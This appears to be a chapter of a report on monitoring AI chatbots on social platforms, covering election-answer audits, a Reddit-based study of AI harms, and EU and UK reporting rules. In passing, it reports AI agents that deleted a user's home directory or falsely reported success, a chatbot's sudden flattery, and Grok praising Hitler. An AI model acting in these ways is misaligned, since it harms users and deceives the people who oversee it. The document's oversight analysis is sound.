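AI Watchman's main weakness is that it tests models through the *developer interface*, which lets programmers send prompts to a model from their own software. ChatGPT itself isn't available that way, so the researchers approximate it by counting a page as refused if either the GPT model or OpenAI's moderation filter rejects it. This is a reasonable guess at how the product works, but it leaves out ChatGPT's system prompt, memory and search tool.

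A dispute before the American midterm elections of November 2026 was about this difference. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, by the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good (2026), draws on more than 150,000 answers from seven chatbots and AI search services, none of them part of a social network. The questions came from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9 percent of the answers about how to vote contained something wrong or outdated, and 5.9 percent could mislead a voter, for example about a deadline. One in three of Claude's answers about voting was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

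According to an NPR report by McQue (2026), *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The non-profit replied that it had got comparable results on Claude's website. They may both be right, since the website's safeguards could do little to correct a wrong deadline. Putting the same questions to both versions on the same day would test this directly. A hundred questions to each would only just distinguish an error rate of 33 percent from one of 20 percent, so a few dozen would be too few. The developer results also matter because other companies use that interface to build apps that voters use too.

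Experts who tested five models on election questions in January 2024 had already written in the Las Vegas Sun that the developer interfaces don't always give the same answers as the chatbots' websites.

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six chatbots in June 2026, including two from social platforms, Meta AI and Grok. Each answered 150 ordinary voters' questions in English, covering ten states. Meta AI gave accurate and complete answers to 61 percent, Grok to 66 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to 89 percent. Meta AI got the date of Election Day wrong in two answers. The margin of error for the two lower scores is about eight points, so GPT-5.5 was clearly better than both, but the gap between Grok and Meta AI is too small to rank one above the other.

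The two platforms' results also measure different things. The researchers questioned Grok through a developer interface. Meta offers nothing comparable, so analysts typed 400 prompts into Meta AI by hand and reset its memory after each one. Meta AI's score should therefore be closer to what voters see. Grok cited no X posts in this test, although on X it replies in threads made up of them.

Testing a model on its own can entirely miss a fault in how it runs on a social platform. When Grok praised Hitler in July 2025, a test through xAI's developer interface would probably have found nothing unusual, because the fault lay in the code that connected Grok to X. To find it, an outside tester had to tag @Grok under a hostile post. Every such test is also a public post, which strangers can read and the company can recognise as a test.

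Testing the product also takes far more work. Giving Meta AI all of AI Watchman's pages 20 times each, at a minute per prompt, would take one person 26 working weeks. Automation would be faster, but a company may prohibit it, and some social media companies have taken legal action against researchers. Metaxa and Engler want legislators to protect audits of this kind, which is separate from researchers' legal access to platform data. A sensible compromise is to run the large set of questions through the developer interface and a few dozen of the most important ones through the product. If the answers begin to differ, the tester knows that the developer interface results no longer represent what users get.

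### From 5.7 million posts to 47 kinds of harm

A repeated test can find faults only in the answers to the questions it includes. CyberScoop described follow-up tests in 2026 in which two models' error rates on voting questions had dropped to zero. But when asked who was running in the primaries for governor, ChatGPT left out candidates 88.9 percent of the time. A dashboard that tracked only the original errors would have missed these omissions and suggested that the problem was solved.

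*Move Fast and Mend Things*, the Google study by Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), is based on people's complaints about AI rather than on questions put to models. The researchers first sampled posts from across Reddit in May and June 2026 and picked the 1,000 forums with the largest share of posts about harm from AI. They then collected 5.7 million posts made in those forums from January 2025 to June 2026. They used one of Google's Gemini models to screen each post, and it flagged about 575,000 as describing a harm from AI or real distress about one.

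The model then summarised each flagged post and extracted short phrases from it, such as "API token leaks". It merged 1.6 million phrases into 43,000 and arranged the 20,000 most common into 12 categories with 47 subcategories. The method starts without a list of harms, as Clio does, but it can also pick up harm to people who never used the product. For example, a patient might object that their doctor typed their records into a chatbot, and a company's logs would not contain that objection. The computing cost $3,515, but the researchers already had access to a large, continuously updated copy of Reddit's posts, which most outsiders lack.

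"Harm" has a broad meaning here. User frustration, which includes complaints about subscriptions, is the largest category, with 45 percent of the posts. Hallucinations and other inaccuracies account for 16 percent, and psychological distress for 14 percent. A post can belong to several categories. For example, a user who reports that a chatbot invented a tax rule is usually frustrated too.

### What precision and recall mean here

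The filter that picked out the 575,000 posts has a *precision* of 0.70, which means that 70 percent of the posts it flags, or about 400,000, are about harm from AI. Its *recall*, the share of all such posts that it finds, is 0.97. Rowe and colleagues chose to accept false flags in order to miss few relevant posts, and expected the later sorting into categories to remove some of the false flags.

The recall figure is much less certain than it looks. Two researchers checked 50 posts that the filter had flagged and 50 that it had passed over. Of the flagged posts, 35 were genuine. Of the others, one was a harm post that the filter had missed. That gives 35 found out of 36, or 0.97. But the filter passed over about nine times as many posts as it flagged, and the balanced sample hides this. If it missed one in 50 of the 5.2 million posts it passed over, it missed about 100,000, and the recall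 for the whole collection is

400,000 / (400,000 + 100,000) = 0.80.

The estimate is also based on only one missed post. The true rate of misses could plausibly be anywhere from one in 2,000 to one in ten, which would put the recall between about 0.99 and 0.42. To narrow that range, the researchers would have to read many more of the posts that the filter rejected.

The filter's missed posts matter less for discovering harms than for counting them. A problem that 5,000 people describe will still show up if the filter loses a fifth of the posts, or even half. But the filter is probably most likely to miss posts that describe an unfamiliar harm in unfamiliar words, which are the posts a search for new harms most needs.

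### Harms the experts had not listed, and the reverse

To see what the complaints added, Rowe and colleagues compared their categories with the AI Risk Repository, a list of 24 kinds of risk that researchers at MIT and elsewhere compiled from expert literature. The Reddit categories fully covered 13 of the 24 and partly covered eight.

The Reddit posts also described harms that the expert list does not name separately, such as grief when a company withdraws or alters a chatbot people have become attached to, and extra work for employees whose managers introduce AI tools before they are ready. Delivery drivers complained that an algorithm set their pay unpredictably, and other users found that a product had used their data for training without clear consent. The posts about privacy fell into four groups, from leaked personal details to surveillance at work, while the expert list has one broad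 entry.

Three risks listed by experts had no category: the concentration of power, environmental damage, and the welfare and rights of AI systems. Too few posts mentioned these subjects to form a group. More than 70 percent of the posts concerned harm to the person writing, and people rarely experience the concentration of power as a personal harm. Few mentions of a slow or widely shared harm on Reddit are therefore not evidence that the harm is small. Weapons development was also missing, and the people who know most about it are unlikely to post.

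### Three trends

Complaints about AI *agents*, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, rose steeply in early 2026, shortly after new tools let models operate people's computers. One user found that an agent had deleted their entire home directory. Others found that an agent had reported success after doing nothing. Posts about exaggerated claims for AI, many of them from workplaces, grew more steadily over the 18 months.

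About 8,500 posts expressed grief over altered or discontinued chatbots, and more than half of them came from three forums. The posts came in bursts, the largest in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o for good. Some users mourned a companion, while others said they didn't want an AI friend, only the tone they were used to and the right to choose it.

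Rowe and colleagues write that these reactions were visible in their data within days. Reddit users did post that quickly, but the researchers built the categories afterwards, using data from the whole period. A team running the same software in August 2025 would have had to recognise a category it had never seen before. Nobody has yet measured how long detection takes when this method is used live. Everyone also knew when to look from OpenAI's announcements, so a fault that no company has announced would be a harder test.

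The method of choosing forums may also exaggerate growth. The researchers selected the 1,000 forums by their share of harm posts in the last two months of the period. This favored forums that filled with complaints in spring 2026 over those that were full of them in early 2025 and then went quiet, which alone would make the total rise over time. It could account for part of the steady growth, though not for the bursts of grief, which ended well before those two months. Choosing the forums afresh for each period, or from the first months of the period, would show how much of the growth comes from the selection method.

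### Who doesn't post, and what the news adds

Reddit's users are younger, more often male, more often American and more educated than the general public. The study also left out comments, short posts and every forum with few posts about AI harm, and the researchers did not test how well their model works in languages other than English. The study is therefore unlikely to include, for example, a grandmother in Brazil who gets bad medical advice from Meta AI on WhatsApp. This is a serious limitation for a company whose apps reach billions of people. The company could, however, run the same software on app reviews or support requests.

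Other people are missing from the study because they don't know that AI has harmed them, such as a woman whose altered photo circulates only in a private group. The study does include posts by people who became targets of sexual images after a widely used tool gained a feature for undressing people in photos. The researchers don't name the tool, but it sounds like Grok. These victims could complain because they could see the pictures on X.

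Press coverage distorts the count in the other direction. Suppose a fault harms 1,000 people a month, and 10 of them post about it. A newspaper then reports the fault. The next month it harms another 1,000 people, but 30 of them post because the article helped them recognise what happened. Another 200 readers post that the story frightens them. The count rises from 10 to 230, although the harm has stayed the same. Google's filter would keep many of those 200 posts, because it accepts posts about hypothetical harms if the writer is clearly distressed.

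The study labels posts by who was affected, so an analyst could exclude the frightened readers by counting only first-hand accounts. In the example, the count would still triple. An analyst could also compare the dates of the posts with the dates of news reports, and check whether the posts describe recent events or old ones. Even then, a rise can come from growing use, because far more people had agents in June 2026 than a year earlier. Complaints could multiply while the risk to each user fell. The researchers also plot each subject's share of all the posts they collected, but that doesn't correct for the number of people using agents.

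Complaints are therefore more useful as a reason to investigate than as a measure of harm. A single post among 575,000 reporting a deleted home directory is enough for an engineer to try to reproduce the fault.

### Changes in chosen behaviour, and harms nobody chose

The faults in Grok, ChatGPT and Meta AI give some idea of what each system can do. The table is a rough judgement, because nobody ran either system on these faults at the time.

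| Fault | The same questions, repeated regularly | Posts on Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's sudden flattery, April 2025 | Yes, if some questions tested for flattery | Yes, within days |
| The milder flattery of the March version | Yes, if the tester compared it with much older versions | Doubtful, since few people noticed |
| Grok's political shift, July 2025 | Yes, and a newspaper found it this way | Doubtful |
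| Grok's praise of Hitler, July 2025 | Only with hostile threads on X itself | Yes, but X users saw it first |
| Meta's romantic chatbots for children | Only from accounts that pose as teenagers | Rarely, unless a parent finds the chat |

Asking the same questions repeatedly works best for detecting gradual changes that no single user could notice, provided somebody chose the right behaviour to test. Complaints are better for finding sudden, visible faults, including ones nobody had thought of. Neither method works well for the case in the last row, which became known because a reporter obtained the rules.

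Combining the two methods costs little. If several people post that ChatGPT has stopped discussing abortion medication, a tester can put the ten abortion pages to the model 20 times each for about $12 and get a first answer soon. If the refusals are real, the tester adds the pages to the regular rounds, where the next change will show up without anyone having to complain. When a regular round shows an odd jump, recent posts may also contain examples of how it affects users.

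Even together, AI Watchman and the Reddit study don't measure how common a harm is. A refusal rate of 20 percent on ten Wikipedia pages doesn't show how many people asked about abortion that week, and 8,500 posts about grief could come from most of the people affected or from a tiny fraction of them. To turn either figure into a number of people, outsiders would need to know how many users asked, and only the company has that count.

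## Reporting duties in EU and UK law: yearly reports, new features and quarterly data

Outsiders rarely know how many of a platform's users encountered a fault, but a government can order the company to disclose the number. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) and the United Kingdom's Online Safety Act both require large platforms to assess the harm their services may cause and report on it. The EU adopted the DSA in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the UK passed its act in 2023. Lawmakers wrote these rules mainly for posts, videos and feeds, and regulators now have to apply them to chatbots that reply to posts.

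### What the Digital Services Act requires, and when

The DSA's strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. The European Commission, the EU's executive, designates each service, and the duties begin four months after it notifies the company. These duties concern *systemic risk*, a serious risk to the public that arises from a very large service's design, functioning or use. Systemic risks fall into four groups under the law: illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, harm to elections and public security, and harm to health, children and well-being, including gender-based violence. Grok's edits of women's photographs would fit at least three of these groups.

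| Article | What the company must do | When |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | Assess systemic risks | At least yearly, and before releasing a feature likely to have a critical impact on them |
| 35 | Reduce those risks | No fixed date |
| 37 | Pay for an independent audit | At least yearly |
| 40 | Give data to regulators and researchers | On request, and in real time for some public data where technically possible |
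| 42 | Publish moderation figures | At least every six months |
| 42 | Publish the risk and audit reports | Within three months of receiving the audit report |

Article 34 requires a yearly assessment and a one-off assessment of new features likely to have a critical impact. Suppose a platform finishes its yearly assessment in August and adds a photo editor to its chatbot in October. The company must assess the editor before releasing it if it thinks a critical impact is likely. Otherwise it can wait until the following August to assess the editor, because Article 34 doesn't require any measurement between assessments.

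Article 35 offers a better basis for continuous monitoring. It requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks, and its examples include stronger internal testing and supervision to detect them. A platform can hardly use figures from August to show that a filter is effective the following March. But the platform may choose other measures from the list, and the article sets no sampling rate or maximum detection delay.

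The auditors check whether the company has met these duties and give an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is positive without comments, the company has a month after receiving the auditors' recommendations to explain what it will do about them. Regulators receive the risk reports soon after the company completes them, but the public may wait much longer. The first assessments were due in August 2023 and became public in November 2024.

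### Who decides that a feature is critical

A company is the first to judge whether a new feature needs its own assessment, and it has reasons to decide against one. An assessment takes time, may delay the launch, and leaves a record that regulators can later use against the company.

X had several occasions to make this judgement in 2025, the last in December, when it added the "Edit Image" button. Grok could already do most of what the button offered, but Article 34 is about the impact on risks, and a button under every picture can greatly increase the number of people who use an existing ability.

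The European Commission is now examining whether X should have sent it an *ad hoc* risk report before deploying Grok features with a critical impact. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026), the press release that opened the case on 26 January, cites this duty. Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, says X will now have to produce the report. A late report might still improve Grok's safeguards, but it can't fulfil a duty to assess the features before their release.

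UK law has a similar trigger. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) lists a duty to update the illegal content assessment before making changes to a service, and the children's assessment before making significant changes. In ordinary English, "significant" is a lower bar than the EU's "critical", so the UK duty should apply to more features. Ofcom, the UK regulator, has begun to apply the duty to Meta. In October 2026 it opened a formal investigation, which The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* (2026) connects to Meta's risk assessment of an Instagram feature called Instants.

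### Three reports without Grok

X has produced three yearly risk reports under the DSA, and none of them mentioned or assessed Grok as a potential risk, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), an article that draws on a forthcoming legal study. More frequent reports would not have fixed this if X had kept the same view of what belonged in them.

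The DSA covers a platform's service and its "related systems". Vergnolle found that Grok comes in three variants and argues that it is either part of X's own service or a related system, so X should have included it in its reporting. The case for leaving Grok out is strongest for its separate website, where pictures stay private unless users share them, and very weak for the @Grok account, which posts its pictures in X's threads. Vergnolle wants the Commission to rule clearly on what counts as a related system, because otherwise companies can choose what to leave out.

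Vergnolle also considers the reports' coverage of child abuse material too narrow. They treated protecting minors mostly as a matter of checking ages and controlling minors' access to X. These measures do not protect a child without an account whose photo someone else uploads and edits. One report called child abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but said X's controls were managing the risk, and classed the material's spread as a "low risk item".

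It is hard to tell from this whether X was dishonest. The company may have believed its rating, and xAI had also rated the risk of sexual exploitation low in its privacy assessment. The rating is too vague for anyone to prove it wrong. If X had predicted that fewer than one in 10,000 of Grok's images would sexualise a child, a regulator could have compared that with CCDH's sample, in which about one in 200 apparently did, about 50 times the predicted maximum.

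The law also gives companies a reason to rate risks as low, because they have to reduce any risk they rate as high but can do less about one they rate as low until somebody checks. Continuous monitoring would not remove this incentive if companies still chose what to count. For example, an hourly chart of X's posts that left out Grok's replies would have had the same gap as the reports.

The advantage of a yearly report over a chart is that it makes a company write down what it thought about a risk, in a document people can read after something goes wrong. X's "low risk item" assessment is now useful evidence for investigators, but it did not help the people in the pictures.

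### The Commission's Grok case

The Commission opened its case about a month after the "Edit Image" button appeared and 12 days after X announced its restrictions of 14 January. It also extended an investigation begun in December 2023 into X's recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts people see, to cover how X uses Grok to rank feeds.

On 3 December 2026, more than ten months after the Commission opened the case, Vergnolle still described the outcome as undecided. The Commission had evidence throughout, since several organisations had counted the pictures before then. A faster signal would have helped X's engineers far more than it would have helped the Commission.

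Investigators need time to obtain internal documents and to respect X's right to answer, and a decision that a court annuls is worse than a late one. The Commission also has quicker options. Bellissens notes that it may impose measures on X during the case if the platform makes no significant changes, and may accept commitments if X offers to correct its failings. X's January restrictions may have made emergency measures harder to justify, although the abuse continued.

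An earlier case against X took two years and ended in December 2025 with a €120 million fine, the first under the DSA. The case partly concerned X's blue checkmarks, which the Commission considered deceptive. Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, report that X is asking the EU's General Court to annul the decision and that the US Justice Department applied in September 2026 to support X. A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission was enforcing EU law "objectively, transparently and with a solid case".

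X is fighting the fine but cooperating in some respects. In July, the Commission approved X's plan for complying with the rules, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). Vergnolle warns that pressure from the US government could weaken enforcement, and that if the Commission can't act on child abuse images, it will struggle with harms that are less clearly illegal.

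### Meta's scam advertisements in four reports

Meta did identify the risk of scam advertisements in its yearly reports, but the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) says that the risk "remained largely unchanged" through the first four. On 3 December 2026, the Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from these advertisements. Millions of them had been shown billions of times in the EU.

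Some scam advertisements used AI-made or altered pictures of public figures to claim that these people had profited from an investment. The advertisements came from scammers rather than Meta's chatbots, but they show how a platform can spread the output of generative models made elsewhere. The Commission thinks Meta failed to properly assess how severe and likely the risk was, or to examine tactics that scammers had used repeatedly. It also faults Meta's detection of fake accounts that post large numbers of scam advertisements.

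Yearly reports were frequent enough to detect a problem that lasted for years. If each report had estimated how often people in the EU saw scam advertisements, the second or third could have shown that Meta's measures were not working. Somebody would still have had to insist on better measures, and enforcement was slow here too. The Commission opened its investigation in April 2024 and took more than two and a half years to reach a preliminary finding.

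Several remedies the Commission suggests are forms of continuous monitoring. Meta could verify advertisers, make it easy for users to report many suspicious advertisements, and exchange signals with banks. Sharing signals with banks would fill a gap in Meta's data. If a pensioner clicks on a fake endorsement and then sends €5,000 to a stranger, Meta can record the click and the bank can record the payment, but neither can easily connect the two on its own.

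This is only the Commission's side of the case, and Meta may now inspect the evidence and reply in writing. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine the company up to 6 percent of its global annual turnover.

When the Commission criticised TikTok's endless feed in February 2026, a TikTok spokesperson called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). In November, the Commission issued a second preliminary finding, on the "rabbit hole effect", in which a user who watches some videos about sadness or body image gets more and more of them (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). A yearly study could find this effect if it followed what individual accounts saw over several weeks, because the feed's basic design stays in place for much longer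 than that.

Grok's image surge was too fast for any such review. The first technical restrictions came about 16 days after the button appeared, so even a monthly report could have missed the surge until after they were in place. The DSA addresses fast harms by requiring an assessment before a critical feature is released, so the definition of a critical feature is very important.

### Researchers' access to data

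Article 40 could help outsiders monitor platforms in two ways. First, qualified researchers can get a platform's publicly accessible data, in real time where technically possible. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and study systemic risks in the EU. The data could include Grok's public replies, so a team might have tracked the daily share of sexualised pictures in December 2025.

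The Commission's December 2025 decision also criticised X for obstructing access to public data, including through terms that stopped eligible researchers from collecting it with their own software. If researchers must first spend months disputing access, a legal right to real-time data is of little use to them during a nine-day surge.

The second route covers data that the public can't see. Researchers apply to the regulator of the country where the platform has its EU base, which for X, Meta and TikTok is Ireland. If the regulator approves them, it asks the platform for the data. The platform can ask for the request to be changed if it doesn't have the data, or if handing it over would endanger security or trade secrets. This route didn't fully open until 29 October 2025, eight weeks before Grok's new button appeared.

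Approved researchers could ask for some of the figures that AI Watchman and the Reddit study lacked, such as how many people asked Meta AI about abortion in a given week, and could also ask for a grader's error rates. Neither request would necessarily require anyone's conversations. But the approval process suits planned research better than emergencies, and companies can't supply private data that they have deliberately made unreadable to themselves, as Meta has with Private Processing on WhatsApp.

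The DSA may not cover all of Meta AI on WhatsApp, because a chatbot's reply to one person looks more like a private message than a post. The law defines a platform as a service that spreads information to the public, and its preamble excludes private messaging.

### ChatGPT's designation and the AI Act

The Commission designated ChatGPT in August 2026. Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards* reports that this brought the number of companies under the stricter rules to 28. With the usual four months' notice, ChatGPT's first risk assessment is due in December 2026.

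The DSA could bring more scrutiny to OpenAI's mental-health figures. Its list of systemic risks includes serious harm to mental well-being, so OpenAI might have to explain to an outside auditor how it assesses the users it estimates to be in crisis. Researchers could also apply for data to check the estimates.

How far this goes depends partly on which of ChatGPT's functions the duties cover. The strict rules apply to platforms and search engines, and ChatGPT is much more like a search engine when it looks up a voting deadline on the web than when a user tells it that the neighbours are spying on them. If the duties covered only search, they could miss the conversations that worry psychiatrists most.

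The EU's AI Act comes much closer to requiring continuous monitoring. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on the systems' performance "throughout their lifetime", following a written plan, and to use the data to check whether the systems still meet the law's requirements. A yearly test would probably not satisfy this duty for a system that changes every week.

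But Article 72 doesn't cover most chatbots on social platforms, because it applies only to high-risk systems. The law defines these mainly by a list of purposes, such as choosing job applicants, marking exams or helping to decide who gets a loan. Giving advice about a break-up, as Meta AI might, is not on the list. A chatbot designed to influence how people vote could count as high-risk, but a general assistant that sometimes answers questions about elections normally doesn't. In 2023, the European Parliament proposed adding the largest platforms' recommender systems to the list, but the final law left them out. EU lawmakers have since postponed the rules for most listed uses to December 2027.

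The AI Act has other duties for the most powerful general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. Under Article 55, their developers must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, and track serious incidents and report them to the authorities. These duties probably cover the models behind several of the big chatbots. However, developers only have to report an incident if it is serious enough, such as grave damage to someone's health or a breach of certain fundamental rights. ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 might not have qualified in its first days, when the best-known examples were of it praising ideas like a soggy cereal café.

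Under the AI Act's preamble, developers of models built into very large platforms may presume that they have met the Act's corresponding duties if they follow the DSA's risk rules, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA doesn't cover. This spares companies from writing the same report twice, but if a platform leaves its chatbot out of its DSA report, as X did, the AI Act may not fill the gap.

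Since early December 2026, the EU has also banned AI tools for undressing people in pictures. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule or better enforcement of the ones it had. With a clear ban, nobody needs to argue about whether a feature is "critical", but regulators still have to find out when a tool breaks it.

### Quarterly data from X

The UK has begun to collect figures from X more often than once a year. In May 2026, X publicly committed to an average review time of no more than 24 hours for posts that UK users report as illegal hate or terrorist content, and to reviewing at least 85 percent of them within 48 hours, both measured over three months. Ofcom (2026) accepted the commitment and will receive performance data every quarter for a year.

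X met both targets in its first report, which Ofcom discussed on 14 October. Its reviews also seem to have become faster since Ofcom gathered evidence earlier in the year. But Ofcom doubted that X was removing illegal content effectively, and the same material seems to reappear on the platform, according to Punto Informatico's *Contenuti illegali su X*, an Italian news report. Evidence was also mixed on whether X had kept up its promised work with outside experts. Ofcom plans to check X's figures with its own tests.

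The targets would allow some very slow reviews, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose users report 1,000 posts in a quarter. X reviews 900 of them after two hours each and the other 100 after nine days each. The average is

(900 × 2 + 100 × 216) / 1,000 = 23.4 hours,

and X has reviewed 90 percent within 48 hours. It meets both targets, even though 100 posts have waited more than a week. These might well be the difficult cases, such as coded threats or posts in languages that few moderators read.

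The figures also measure how quickly X reviews a post, whether or not it removes it. If a moderator wrongly decides after ten minutes that a post is legal, the average review time improves. If someone posts the same video ten times and X reviews every copy within an hour, all ten count as successes. Timing starts only when a user reports a post, so the figures leave out the hours or weeks before that, and posts that nobody reports.

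Ofcom could ask for better measures, such as how many people saw a post before X removed it, or how often removed material came back within a week. In its own tests, Ofcom could send X a set of posts whose legal status experts had already agreed on, and count how many X judged correctly. A target for the slowest 5 percent of reviews would show the delays that an average hides.

Quarterly reports are periodic assessments, so they are poorly suited to faults that last hours, such as Grok's praise of Hitler in July 2025. Ofcom discussed the first report five months after X made its commitment. The reports are better suited to gradual problems, such as a moderation team that slowly falls behind, and four in a row should show whether an improvement lasts. But the commitment concerns user reports about hate and terrorism, so it would have done little to reveal the image abuse.

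### What Ofcom knew about Grok

Ofcom acted quickly once the images were in the news. Ofcom (2026) says it contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. Before that, it seems to have known little about what Grok did to people's photos. Its chair, Ian Cheshire, told Parliament's Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee in October, "Until we got into the investigation, we did not know; it just appeared" (*Oral evidence*, 2026).

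Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, records that Ofcom then ran a "behavioural audit" of X and Grok in February and March, in which researchers used accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled. Fontana and colleagues collected Grok's public replies in almost the same weeks. Comparing the two sets of results would be especially useful because Fontana and colleagues counted what users actually asked for, while the audit used requests that researchers chose.

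The investigation was still open at the last update on 14 October, with no finding against X. While investigating, Ofcom had also discovered that accounts without a verified age could still see some pornography on X. X changed its system after Ofcom raised this, and Ofcom set aside that part of the case. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the remaining case concerns X's duties to protect people in the UK from illegal content. If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to believe that X failed to meet these duties, it will issue a provisional notice, and X can respond before a final decision. Ofcom aims to publish another update before the end of the year.

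Ofcom decided in February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this investigation. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that the Online Safety Act covers a chatbot only if the service lets users interact with one another, searches for information or produces pornography. The same model can therefore come under different rules in an X thread and in a private app. According to Punto Informatico, X has stopped people with UK internet addresses from using the Grok app for pornographic content, but users can get around this with a VPN, which makes a connection appear to come from another country.

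### The ruling on Ofcom's data demands

Ofcom has also tried to get regular data for its own use. In February 2026 it sent formal notices to Meta, TikTok and X asking for six kinds of information, including user numbers, how many posts each company had removed or made less visible, and how many users had seen harmful content. The last figure is the most valuable for monitoring because it comes close to measuring prevalence and outsiders cannot calculate it.

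The companies went to court. X called the notice "the most burdensome information request X has received from any regulator" and said it would cost millions of pounds. This may be partly true even if computing is cheap, because engineers would have to agree on definitions, find old records and write new software. Companies also use different categories, so a figure for "harmful content" on X might not be comparable with one for TikTok.

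London's High Court rejected the challenge on 30 October. The companies had argued that Ofcom was using the notices to get around the limits of a separate system that Parliament had created for public transparency reports, with narrower contents and a start no earlier than June 2026. The judges disagreed because the two powers have different purposes. Administrative Court Blog's *Information notices under the Online Safety Act* (2026) explains that transparency reports are for publication, while the notices give Ofcom information it needs for its own work.

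TikTok also argued that Ofcom had decided by late 2024 that it wanted an in-house database and then looked for a legal reason to build one. The court accepted that Ofcom may have wanted the data early on, but found that it had consulted the companies and kept an open mind. The judges also rejected the argument that the demands were disproportionate. TikTok said it was considering the judgment. Meta said it was disappointed and that information-gathering on this scale "goes beyond what is necessary or proportionate".

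The ruling makes regular monitoring by Ofcom more realistic. Ofcom could ask for comparable figures several times a year, provided each request is proportionate, and use the first set as a baseline. The court noted that Ofcom might not be able to publish the information lawfully, so the public may see little of it, and journalists and researchers could still depend on what the companies choose to disclose. Cheshire told the committee that Ofcom should share some metrics because the debate relies too much on individual experiences.

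Ofcom would also need people to read the figures and act on them, and it has about 450 staff for online safety. Monthly data is of limited use if each decision based on it takes a year to defend. Cheshire said that in the week of the hearing, Ofcom's head of legal was one of two people in court against 50 lawyers from Meta, TikTok and X.

Ofcom has one power that comes closer to continuous monitoring. According to Linklaters' *The UK's Online Safety Act heats up*, Ofcom said in May that it was exploring remote inspections, in which its staff could watch a company's moderation systems and algorithms "in real time". It had earlier indicated that it would keep these for the most serious cases. Such an inspection could reveal faults that a company leaves out of its reports, but only if it lasted long enough or came at the right moment. An inspection of Grok's image tool on 22 December 2025 alone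 would have missed almost everything that went wrong.

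## How a platform-wide monitoring system could work

A regulator that inspects a chatbot on a single day can easily miss what goes wrong the following week. The company that runs the chatbot can measure it every day, and most of the necessary methods already exist. Imagine a large platform whose public chatbot, much like @Grok, writes 100 million replies a day. About 10,000 of them, or one in 10,000, harass somebody. At 9.04 one Tuesday morning, an engineer adds a sentence to the system prompt telling the chatbot to match the tone of the thread. Harassment doubles to 20,000 replies a day. (These numbers, like others about this platform, are invented.)

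### From a prompt edit to a new test

The system starts with a log of every change to the model, system prompt, filters, search tools and visible features, so it has an entry for 9.04. The log must also record changes to the graders and the rules. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram appears to rise from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.09–0.11 percent in late 2025. Meta attributes the rise to changes in how it trained its reviewers and organised their work. Without a log of such changes, an analyst could spend days investigating an increase in nudity that never happened.

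Next, software draws a random sample of 100,000 replies from the day's traffic. On a normal day, about ten of them contain harassment, and that number typically varies by three in either direction by chance. The company can improve its estimate by adding a targeted sample. Suppose a filter that takes little compute marks 1 million of the day's replies as risky, and this group includes 8,000 of the day's 10,000 harassing replies. If the company grades 20,000 extra replies from the risky group, it finds about 160 harassing ones. It has to give each of these much less weight than a harassing reply from outside the group, because it sampled risky replies at a much higher rate. With the right weights, the typical error in the estimated daily total of harassing replies falls from about 3,200 to about 1,500. To get the same improvement from random sampling alone, the company would need a random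 sample four times as large.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind at Pinterest, an image-sharing platform. Pinterest has run it daily for over a year, on users' posts rather than a chatbot's replies. The system picks risky posts more often, and this found 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling without that preference, for the same number of labels. In a simulation, a moderate preference for risky posts narrowed the margin of error by about 46 percent, but an extreme preference made the margin 2.9 times as wide as it was under the moderate one. When the preference is extreme, a single violation among the posts that the system rarely picks counts for so much that it can swing the whole estimate.

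A language model grades the sample. False flags can hide a real increase in harassment, even if their number stays constant. Suppose the grader correctly flags the ten harassing replies and wrongly flags another 90. When harassment doubles, the count rises only from 100 to 110, which could easily be chance. An alarm strict enough to avoid frequent false alarms would detect the doubling on fewer than one day in 20. A second, more careful model should therefore reread the flagged replies before they are counted. People then check a subset, say 500 flagged and 500 unflagged replies a day, to measure the models' errors and correct the estimate. At two minutes per reply, this requires about six full-time reviewers.

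The system compares the day's count with the baseline and alerts an employee on duty if the difference is large enough. At Pinterest, staff initially doubt a sudden rise, because errors in grading rare violations tend to push the figure up. They regrade the posts and send those that most affect the estimate to experts. On the imagined platform, a reviewer would read the 20 harassing replies and see that most came from hostile threads. An hourly breakdown would show that the rise began soon after nine, and the log would indicate that the prompt was the cause.

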